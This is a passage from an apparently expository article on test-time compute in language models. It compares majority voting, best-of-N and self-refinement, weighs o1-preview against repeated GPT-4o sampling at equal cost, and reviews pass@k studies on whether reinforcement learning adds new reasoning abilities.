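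Most of these gains come early. In the Llama 3 8B results on MATH, raising the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 increased pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best accuracy from practical methods of choosing an answer, including voting, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

A user can also sample fewer answers on easy problems. Komiyama and colleagues stopped sampling once the answers agreed strongly enough. On MATH-500, an average of about three answers per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. Token use fell by less, because the problems that stop early tend to have short answers. Still, a comparison at equal compute could underrate repeated sampling if it uses the same number of answers for every problem.

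### Best-of-N

Best-of-N uses a scorer to rate N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a program that runs tests, a separate model trained to rate answers (a reward model), or the model that wrote the answers. With a perfect scorer, best-of-N is as accurate as pass@N. It can select a right answer that only one attempt in a hundred produces, which voting can't do.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many answers each method needs. The result depends on Δ, the probability that the model gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives its most common wrong answer. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and the most common wrong answer 20%, Δ is 0.1.

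After n answers, the right one leads by nΔ votes on average, while chance shifts the lead by roughly √n votes. The lead reliably exceeds this noise only when nΔ is larger than √n, which means n must be larger than about 1/Δ². Best-of-N needs the right answer to appear only once. Each attempt produces it with probability at least Δ, so about 1/Δ attempts are enough. With Δ = 0.1, voting needs on the order of 100 answers and best-of-N on the order of 10. To be 95% sure of success, the theorem's guarantees require about 600 for voting and 60 for best-of-N.

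The result assumes that the right answer is the model's most likely one and that the scorer ranks it above all others. If the first assumption fails, Δ is zero or negative and voting doesn't work. In the earlier example, with the right answer at 5% and a wrong one at 30%, no number of votes would help, while a perfect scorer would need about 20 attempts on average before the right answer appeared. The paper justifies the second assumption by pointing out that the model's own answer probabilities would rank the right answer first whenever it is the most likely one. But nobody can read those probabilities off directly when many lines of reasoning lead to each answer, and estimating them takes many samples, as voting does.

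The theorem shows how much a good checker can raise accuracy, but real scorers are often not good enough to achieve that gain. Komiyama's team tested several ways of choosing among five gpt-oss-20b answers on AIME 2025. Voting scored about 85%, and the reward models, language-model judges and other methods scored 83% or less. A perfect scorer would have reached 91%. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), voting and best-of-N over 16 answers both raised a Llama model from 71.5% to 81.0% on a set of mathematics questions. But a bad scorer can make best-of-N less accurate than taking a single answer. On an object-counting task, a small reasoning model scored 61.2% with one answer, 70.8% with voting and 54.0% with best-of-N.

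*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that combining the two methods, by weighting votes with a scorer's ratings, can also keep failing as the number of answers grows, even when the ratings are exactly right. A common wrong answer can collect enough low-rated votes to beat a rare right one.

### Asking the model to criticize its own work

Repeated sampling seems crude because the model makes each attempt without using the others. Researchers have proposed many cleverer ways to use the same number of tokens, such as asking a model to criticize and rewrite its answer. These methods often beat a single answer, but they also use several times as many tokens.

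In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven such methods and prompting styles with majority voting that used the same number of tokens. The experiments ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Each model wrote 16 independent answers to every question, which gave a curve of voting accuracy against tokens. Mirzaei then counted all the tokens each method used, including those for critiques and checks, and compared its score with the voting curve at that token count.

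The experiment produced 36 comparisons, because only four of the methods ran on the largest model. No method reliably beat the vote in any of them. In ten, a method did reliably worse than the vote after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. Only two of those ten results remained significant under a stricter correction across all 36.

The three methods that had the model inspect its own work did worst. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, it reflects on its attempt and tries again, and Mirzaei used a version forced to run every round. In best-of-N, the model chooses among eight of its own answers. These methods scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons, but the comparisons shared questions and baseline answers, so they provide much less evidence than 18 independent ones would. On the largest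 model, Self-Refine and the forced Reflexion trailed the vote by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

Mirzaei had to force Reflexion to run because the original method retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers correct, so it never retried. Its score looked respectable for the compute used, but it came from a single attempt.

The cleanest comparison used the same eight answers twice. The model picked the one it thought best, and a program separately counted which answer was the most common:

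| Model size and test | Model chooses | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting votes was more accurate than using the model's choice in every row, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at 7 billion parameters. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. When the two disagreed and exactly one was right, the model's choice was correct in at most a third of cases.

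These results come from small models without reasoning training, tested on math questions with a single correct answer. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than five or six points, so it doesn't rule out modest benefits. Counting only the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method gave a readable answer put best-of-N with the 7-billion-parameter model 2.7 points ahead of the vote instead of 2.4 behind. Larger models may be better judges of their own work, but Mirzaei did not test any.

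Even so, the experiment shows why a method that uses more tokens has to beat repeated sampling, not just a single answer. Voting over 16 answers raised the Qwen models' scores by 3 to 14 points with no new idea. Some of o1's lead over a single answer from GPT-4o may be the same kind of gain.

The right repeated-sampling baseline depends on the task. On AIME a user has no checker, so the realistic comparison is with a majority vote. Pass@k is the realistic comparison where reliable tests exist. Beating the older model's pass@k with equal inference compute is harder than beating its majority vote, because no method of choosing among the older model's k answers could score higher than pass@k.

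## Reasoning models against repeated sampling at equal cost

A user with a fixed budget for a hard question can buy one long answer from a reasoning model or a batch of short answers from an ordinary one. The size of the batch depends on how the user measures the budget. Suppose that o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, writes 6,000 tokens for one answer and GPT-4o writes 500. LLM Stats' *GPT-4o vs o1-preview* lists output prices of $60 per million tokens for o1-preview and $10 for GPT-4o. One o1-preview answer then equals:

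| Yardstick | Number of GPT-4o answers |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | 12 |
| Output cost in dollars | 72 |
| Waiting time | as many as the user can run at once |
| Compute | unknown |

Matching tokens means counting everything a method generates, as Mirzaei did. Token counts are a more consistent measure than running time, which also depends on the hardware and on how much of the work can run in parallel. But each new token draws on all the text before it, so part of the compute for an answer grows with the square of its length, as Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues note in *Let Me Think!* (2025). One 6,000-token answer involves about 18 million links between tokens, while twelve 500-token answers involve about 1.5 million in total. The rest of the compute grows only in proportion to length, so the overall difference is much smaller, but matching tokens still gives the long answer somewhat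 more compute.

Comparing the models at equal dollar cost probably favors GPT-4o. OpenAI charged six times as much for an o1-preview token, but it did not disclose whether the token took six times as much compute. If it took less, equal spending would buy GPT-4o more compute than o1-preview used. A reasoning model that passes this harder test by beating 72 GPT-4o answers would almost certainly beat 12 as well.

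Matching waiting time favors sampling far more than the other yardsticks do, because a user can request a thousand answers at once and wait only for the slowest. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compared two ways of using 442,000 tokens with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 2024 AIME. The first wrote them all in sequence and scored 90.4. The second wrote several drafts in parallel, condensed them into a summary and wrote a new answer from it. It scored 90.6 with only 172,000 tokens in sequence, which made it about 2.6 times faster. Waiting time matters to someone who needs an answer quickly, but it is a poor measure of whether a model has become more efficient, since the total cost can be any size.

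Whichever measure is used, the rule for picking the final answer must also be one the user could apply, which on AIME means a majority vote rather than pass@k. Any tokens used to pick the answer count toward the budget.

### OpenAI's 64-answer comparison

OpenAI's o1 announcement contains most of what a first comparison needs. Its appendix gives each model's accuracy with one answer and with a majority vote of 64, in percent:

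| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

On AIME, the vote closed about 12% of the gap between GPT-4o and a single o1-preview answer, and about 6% of the gap to o1. On GPQA Diamond, it closed roughly a quarter of the gap to o1-preview and a fifth of the gap to o1, but the vote over 64 GPT-4o answers still scored 17 points below a single o1-preview answer.

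GPT-4o's reported scores are inconsistent on GPQA Diamond as well as on AIME, where the 12% figure is unexplained. OpenAI's o1-mini announcement lists GPT-4o at 53.6% on GPQA Diamond, three points above the figure in the appendix. That difference is more than half the total gain from voting, but both are much smaller than the remaining gap.

On GPQA, one o1-preview answer beat a vote over repeated GPT-4o samples by 89.4% to 68.6% in physics and by 59.9% to 43.0% in chemistry. In biology the two nearly tied, at 65.9% and 63.2%. That fits the earlier finding that thinking helps less when a question mostly requires knowing something, but the overall averages imply that only about a tenth of the questions are biology, so the gap there amounts to about half a question.

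Voting also helped the reasoning models, adding 12.1 points to o1-preview's AIME score and 8.9 to o1's, compared with 4.1 to GPT-4o's. Voting over 64 answers from o1-preview would therefore give better results than voting over 64 from GPT-4o, but it would cost much more.

### What the 64 answers would have cost

OpenAI did not publish token counts for these runs, so this cost estimate assumes a 200-token question, billed again for every answer, and GPT-4o answers of 300 to 1,000 tokens. It uses prices that LLM Stats listed in May 2026 and assumes they also applied in September 2024. Input prices are $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o and $15 for o1-preview, and output prices are as above.

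The length of o1-preview's answers is the biggest unknown. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He et al., 2025) includes an AIME problem that took a later open reasoning model 6,099 tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 on AIME. A range of 3,000 to 20,000 tokens seems reasonable for o1-preview.

| What the user buys | Cost per question |
|---|---|
| 64 GPT-4o answers of 300 tokens | $0.22 |
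| 64 GPT-4o answers of 500 tokens | $0.35 |
| 64 GPT-4o answers of 1,000 tokens | $0.67 |
| One o1-preview answer of 3,000 tokens | $0.18 |
| One o1-preview answer of 6,000 tokens | $0.36 |
| One o1-preview answer of 20,000 tokens | $1.20 |

In the middle of both ranges, the GPT-4o vote and the o1-preview answer cost almost exactly the same. At the extremes, the vote costs from a fifth to nearly four times as much as the answer. So OpenAI's comparison was probably within a factor of about five of equal cost. GPT-4o probably used more tokens, with 32,000 against o1-preview's 6,000 in the middle case.

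Under the estimate least favorable to GPT-4o, a GPT-4o answer uses 300 tokens and an o1-preview answer uses 20,000. The cost of one o1-preview answer would then have covered about 340 GPT-4o answers instead of 64. The extra answers probably wouldn't have mattered much, since voting gains little after the first hundred or so. Even if GPT-4o had kept gaining 4.1 points for every 64-fold increase in answers, it would have needed roughly 50 trillion times as many to reach o1-preview's 44.6%.

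None of this applies to o1 itself, which ran on the maximum compute setting at an undisclosed cost. The 61-point gap on AIME between GPT-4o's vote and o1 may therefore partly reflect a large difference in spending. The o1-preview column is the better evidence, although OpenAI did not specify that model's compute setting.

Epoch AI soon tested the question with far larger budgets, The Decoder reported. Its researchers gave GPT-4o increasing numbers of output tokens on GPQA, using majority voting in one experiment and repeated revision of an answer in another. Accuracy rose slightly but remained well below o1-preview's, even at a million tokens. A gap remained after accounting for o1-preview's higher price. Epoch extrapolated that GPT-4o would still be more than 10 points behind with $1,000 of output tokens.

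Epoch's researchers cautioned that their result did not prove o1-preview had better algorithms, since better training data might also explain the gap. Whatever the explanation, a user could not have matched o1-preview's accuracy on GPQA by spending the same amount on GPT-4o with these two methods.

### Whether a better checker would have changed the result

The weakest part of this case against repeated sampling is its reliance on majority voting, because a good scoring model might have picked out right answers that were too rare to win the vote. For o1, OpenAI drew 1,000 answers per AIME problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and got 93%, ten points above o1's majority vote over 64 answers. OpenAI did not report GPT-4o's result with the same scoring function, or how often at least one of GPT-4o's 64 answers was right.

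According to the announcement, OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit using the public test cases, tests the model wrote itself and a learned scorer. It earned 213 points, nearly 60 more than the 156 it would have averaged by submitting candidates at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

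OpenAI came closest to giving GPT-4o the same help in a simulated Codeforces contest that allowed ten submissions. GPT-4o earned a rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors, while o1 earned 1,673 and the further-trained version 1,807. The gap remained with ten attempts and a real judge, but OpenAI did not equalize the cost of those attempts. A thousand GPT-4o programs per problem, filtered by good tests, would be much harder to beat, and the announcement provides no evidence about that comparison.

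### One long answer or many short ones from the same model

GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in training as well as in answer length. Later experiments kept the model the same, or nearly the same, and varied only how it used its tokens.

*L1* (2025) trained small models with reinforcement learning to control the length of their reasoning, then compared longer chains with majority votes that used the same total number of tokens. Voting almost always did worse. It still improved every reasoning model, in some cases by more than 10%. But an ordinary mathematics model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Math, barely gained from voting, while a reasoning model with answers of about the same length gained a lot. In OpenAI's AIME table, GPT-4o also gained least from voting. Reasoning training may increase the gain from repeated sampling as well as improve single answers.

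Mirtaheri and colleagues explain why one long chain can beat any practical number of short ones. In their puzzle, the model gets a list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate networks, and the model has to say which of two endpoints connects to a given starting point. They proved that when each network is a single line of 20 links, a method that looks up one point's neighbors at a time is right exactly half the time if it stops after nine lookups. With 19 lookups, it can be right every time. Taking a vote among many nine-lookup runs doesn't help, because each run is only guessing.

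They also built networks with forks and dead ends, and trained small models on them from scratch. One learned to write only the shortest route. It couldn't see far enough ahead to choose correctly at each fork, so it was effectively guessing, and its chance of guessing the whole route was

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

for a network with d stages. At five stages that is 1 in 768. Even with a perfect checker, the user would need more than 500 answers for an even chance of getting one right. A model that had learned to write out its entire search, dead ends included, solved these networks in one answer.

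The researchers then gave a similar puzzle to three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Each needed roughly a thousand tokens in a single chain to do better than chance, and voting over shorter chains barely helped.

The researchers chose this puzzle because its steps have to happen in order, so the result shows only that some problems favor longer chains. They say that the best mix of chain length and number of chains may depend on the problem, and that once chains were long enough, improving results by adding more chains took less compute than lengthening them. The proof about lookups covers an idealized procedure, and nobody has proved that language models obey the same limit.

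Long tasks with many dependent steps may be a more natural example. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on such a task, carried out turn by turn. At each turn, the researchers sampled enough answers without chain of thought to match the average number of tokens the model used with it, then took a majority vote. Voting helped only marginally. The model still did worse than a larger model without chain of thought, and much worse than it did with its own chain of thought. The paper contrasts this with mathematics and common-sense questions, where other researchers have found voting highly competitive.

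*Does Thinking More always Help?* reached the opposite conclusion on mathematics. It tested three small models trained on R1's output, comparing a majority vote over repeated samples with a single chain of reasoning that the software kept extending by adding the word "Wait". The smallest model normally used 385 tokens on a grade-school arithmetic problem. Extending its chain to about 16,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 11.8%, while spending the same number of tokens on a vote raised it by 10.1%. Across the study, the vote beat the extended chain by up to 22% at this token count.

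This comparison favored voting, because the other model would normally stop after 385 tokens but had to write about forty times as much on an easy problem.

### Mixing long and short, and choosing the shortest

Most of the successful methods combine reasoning models with repeated sampling. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* compared methods by waiting time, giving OpenAI's o3-mini an effective budget of 49,000 tokens and at most 16,000 thinking tokens per call. One long chain scored 76.9%, improving a single draft over several rounds scored 81.5%, and writing parallel drafts, condensing them and refining the result scored 86.7%. The parallel drafts use extra tokens without lengthening the wait, so the last method's lead would probably be smaller at equal total cost.

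Short answers are also better than average, as Muennighoff and colleagues found when they filtered the *s1* model's answers by length. Two studies use this to choose answers without a checker. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) takes a vote among only the shortest few answers. When the answers are generated one after another, the software stops any attempt that grows longer than the ones it is keeping. At small budgets, keeping either one or three answers beat an ordinary majority vote that used as many thinking tokens. At larger budgets, keeping three still did. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) returns the shortest answer and stops the others early, and it too got more accuracy per token than a vote.

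A user can therefore do better than an ordinary majority vote over a batch of answers. These studies tested models that write long chains of thought and sometimes overthink, and choosing the shortest answer helps with such models. GPT-4o's answers are already short, so this method may help it less.

### Reasoning models that skip the thinking

Ma and colleagues tested the value of long thinking most directly, by removing it. They filled in the thinking stage of their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with a sentence saying that thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its solution. On the AIME problem mentioned earlier, this cut the response from 6,099 tokens to 373.

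"Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking" compares reasoning models with and without their thinking stage on seven tests, from competition mathematics to programming, with both modes limited to about the same number of tokens. Below roughly 3,000 tokens per answer, skipping the thinking was generally more accurate. On the AMC, an easier contest than AIME, models scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it, using about 700 tokens. Programming was an exception, since skipping the thinking stage saved few tokens on those problems.

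With many answers per problem, the result depends on how the user chooses among them. These are their results, in percent, at the largest token limit per answer for which they reported both modes:

| Test and limit | pass@k, thinking | pass@k, skipping | Vote, thinking | Vote, skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, 4,000 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
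| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 55.5 |

Skipping the thinking scores higher in every row on pass@k, which requires an answer key. Under majority voting, it scores higher in one row, by one problem out of 30, ties in two, and scores 3.6 points lower in the last. The paper's headline results for these tests instead use a rule that gives more weight to answers the model was confident about. Under that rule, skipping leads on AMC, 85.0% to 77.5%, where majority voting gave a tie, but thinking still leads on OlympiadBench.

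Formal proofs give the strongest evidence for sampling, because a program called Lean checks each proof and the user can therefore pick a correct one. On MiniF2F, several attempts per problem without thinking scored 36.4% and used about 190,000 tokens across the whole test, while one full-length attempt per problem with thinking scored 34.8% and used 744,000. On ProofNet, sampling scored 6.9% and thinking scored 5.5%, and sampling again used about a quarter of the tokens. Sampling also had a shorter waiting time on both tests.

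The mathematics results are open to more objections. A token limit cuts the thinking mode off partway through, when the skipping mode has usually written most of a solution. In the full-length comparison on OlympiadBench, which avoids this problem, the skipping mode scored 55.8% to the thinking mode's 54.1% with a ninth of the waiting time. But if it drew 16 answers per problem, the most the researchers used on that test, it could have used nearly twice as many tokens as the single long answer. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that skipping was as good or better on simple problems and that thinking brought notable gains only on challenging ones. It then trained models to choose between the two.

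A model that skips its thinking stage still has its reasoning training, so these results don't show that an older model could have kept up. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no reasoning training. It scored well below the reasoning model, with or without thinking, on both AIME exams, programming and the formal proofs. But with enough attempts, it closed most of the pass@k gap on the AMC and OlympiadBench.

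## Whether the starting model could already reach the answer

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, an ordinary Qwen model given enough attempts closed most of its pass@k gap with the reasoning model on two of the easier tests. Some researchers think reasoning training generally makes right answers more frequent without making new ones possible.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, and reasoning training raises this to 60%. The starting model would need about 45 attempts to have the same 60% chance of at least one right answer, so the training saves the user about 44 attempts. In Ord's terms, it moves the curve to the left. If the starting model's chance was zero, no number of attempts would have helped, and the training has given the model a new ability.

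To tell these cases apart, researchers compare a starting model with its trained version on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. They raise k into the hundreds.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics. These models had been trained only to predict text, and other groups had already released versions trained further with reinforcement learning. Yue's team drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from each starting model and its trained version. Both got the same prompt, without worked examples, and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The temperature, which sets how randomly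 a model picks each token, was 0.6 for both.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models that other groups had trained to do well on AIME began nearly 30% ahead of their starting models on the 2024 exams but eventually fell behind. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics questions about images.

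The curves can cross because training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about fifty programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

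Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it along the way. These are its scores, in percent, on 821 similar problems kept out of the training and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Competition, k = 1 | Competition, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
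| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, while pass@256 on the competition problems fell by about five points. On MATH-500, however, the trained model was slightly ahead at pass@256 after 150 steps, and in a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six finished ahead of the starting model on this measure, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These results don't fit the paper's claim that starting models overtake trained ones on every benchmark, though the largest lead is only six problems out of 500.

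The researchers raised the trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the starting model's, which helped a little but did not close the gap. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 did not close it either.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. After the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had learned to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek's R1, its pass@k curve was well above the starting model's throughout. So pass@k can detect new abilities that training adds. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what its starting model could already do, but they left open whether much more of it would.

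### Lucky guesses

When k is large, the starting model could find the right answer just by guessing. On AIME, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed the problems that the starting model occasionally got right without showing its working, which left 18 of the 30. Seven of these were among the hardest the starting model solved. One was ambiguous, and the model had at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model had one for four of six. Programming provides another check, since guesses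 almost never produce code that passes every test, and the curves crossed there too.

This is decent evidence against pure luck, but the AIME samples are tiny. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints in full shows how hard it can be to judge whether a correct answer was luck. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of a list of items. The starting model gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible, and reaches the correct answer, 73, after two more tries. On the way, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the answer is partly an accident because the two errors cancel.

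### Twenty-nine arithmetic problems

In September 2026, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at the individual problems that a model gained from training. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, and that its trained version got right. They then drew 64 answers to each from the starting model:

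| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the starting model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 100% |

All 29 were therefore within the starting model's reach. But GSM8K is school arithmetic, and the starting model already solved these problems almost a quarter of the time on one random attempt. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model is also very small by current standards. The result shows that training can produce gains of this kind, but it is weak evidence about problems that are hard for the starting model.

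The same work suggests that much of the early gain on such tests comes from learning the required answer format, not from better reasoning. In a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, a short course of reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A further 2,000 training steps did improve the answers themselves, raising the share correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

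Prompting can also replace some of the training. In another of the team's tests, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the starting model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. Yue's team gave its raw models no worked examples, and noted that without them such models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text. Part of the jump from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 probably comes from fixing such output. GPT-4o was a finished product when OpenAI compared it with o1, so formatting probably explains little of o1's lead.

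### How many attempts the training saves

If training mostly makes existing answers more frequent, the next step is to measure how much it saves. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, provide the necessary figures. They trained the raw 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning and tested both versions on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Their pass@k scores, in percent, were:

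| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

Four attempts by the starting model slightly beat one by the trained model. This gap shrank as the trained model's number of attempts, k, grew. To match it, the starting model needed a bit less than twice as many attempts at k = 64 and no extra attempts at k = 256. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the trained model similarly led by 8.6 points at k = 1 but trailed by 1.5 at k = 256.

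But a comparison at equal inference compute should count tokens rather than attempts, because the trained model wrote about twice as much per answer (6,504 tokens on average, against 3,248). The fourfold saving in attempts is therefore only about twofold in tokens. At equal tokens, the two models tie when the trained model has 64 attempts and the starting model has 128. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Ord assumed, a twofold saving equals about six months of progress.

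All of this assumes that someone can pick out the right answer, which a user can't do on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also report majority votes over 16 answers for each exam year. Over the four years combined, the starting model's vote solved 20 of the 120 problems (16.7%) and the trained model's vote solved 31 (25.8%). The starting model's vote did slightly worse than a single answer from the trained model, which averaged 19.3% in the same run, even though the vote used about eight times as many tokens. The gap is only about three problems, but it suggests that training cut the tokens needed by a factor of about eight or more for a user with no checker, compared with about two for a user with a perfect checker.

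This difference weakens the claim that training adds nothing new. If training turns a rare right answer into the model's most common one, the user gets an answer that voting over any number of the starting model's samples would not have selected, even if that model could sometimes produce it.

For the hybrid column, the researchers let the starting model write the text but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. In their main run, this recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Just forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%, but fixed rules for inserting "Wait" lowered accuracy below the starting model's.

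At 256 attempts the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, six points more than the trained model. It was almost as far ahead of the starting model, although the margin of error for that lead just includes zero. So the training taught the model useful choices that its own pass@256 score didn't reflect. Its answers had also become less varied, which may explain the lower score, but the researchers caution that they have not shown this. The results also don't prove that training created new lines of reasoning, since a limited number of attempts can't show everything a model might write. The hybrid also takes more compute than either model alone, because it runs both for every token.

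### Solutions that appear only after training

The most direct reply to Yue's team is that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one is right, its success rate is probably around one in eight, and a model with that rate solves the problem within 256 attempts almost every time. More training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the model favor a narrower set of answers and so lose solutions to other problems.

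In their own run, 15 extra passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that changing the training procedure improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

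Sampling the starting model again would have solved some of the problems counted as newly solvable. A problem that the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 36% chance in 1,024. The rise in average pass@256 is better evidence because it counts losses as well as gains.

Ordinary tests are poor places to look for new abilities, since the starting model may already solve nearly everything. As Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, point out, many small open models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME within 1,024 attempts. With so little left to gain, the curves of any two models have to meet. The team therefore collected 181 high-school competition problems that at least one of a set of small models had failed in all 1,024 attempts. For each trained model, they counted how many of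 its starting model's failures it could solve in 1,024 attempts of its own:

| Trained model | Training method | Starting model's failures | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron version 1, 1.5 billion | reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron version 2, 1.5 billion | more reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
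| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

Reinforcement learning produced a gain in every case, but a much smaller one than distillation did, and part of its gain may be due to luck in resampling. The training setups differ too much for an exact comparison. Skywork-OR1, the best of the reinforcement-trained models, had a training method that kept its answers more varied, which fits Chen's explanation.

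The models in the Nemotron rows come from ProRL, a project whose researchers argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. On this benchmark, the extra training added two problems out of 115. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's more favorable evidence came from puzzles that the starting model was bad at.

The clearest cases of a model gaining a new ability also come from artificial tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* used Manufactoria-HAS, a family of synthetic problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test cases with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages on 742 training cases. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) built problems whose ordinary solutions become harder to fit within a 256-token limit as the difficulty rises. The starting model was practically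 unable to produce complete solutions to the hardest ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved them within 16.

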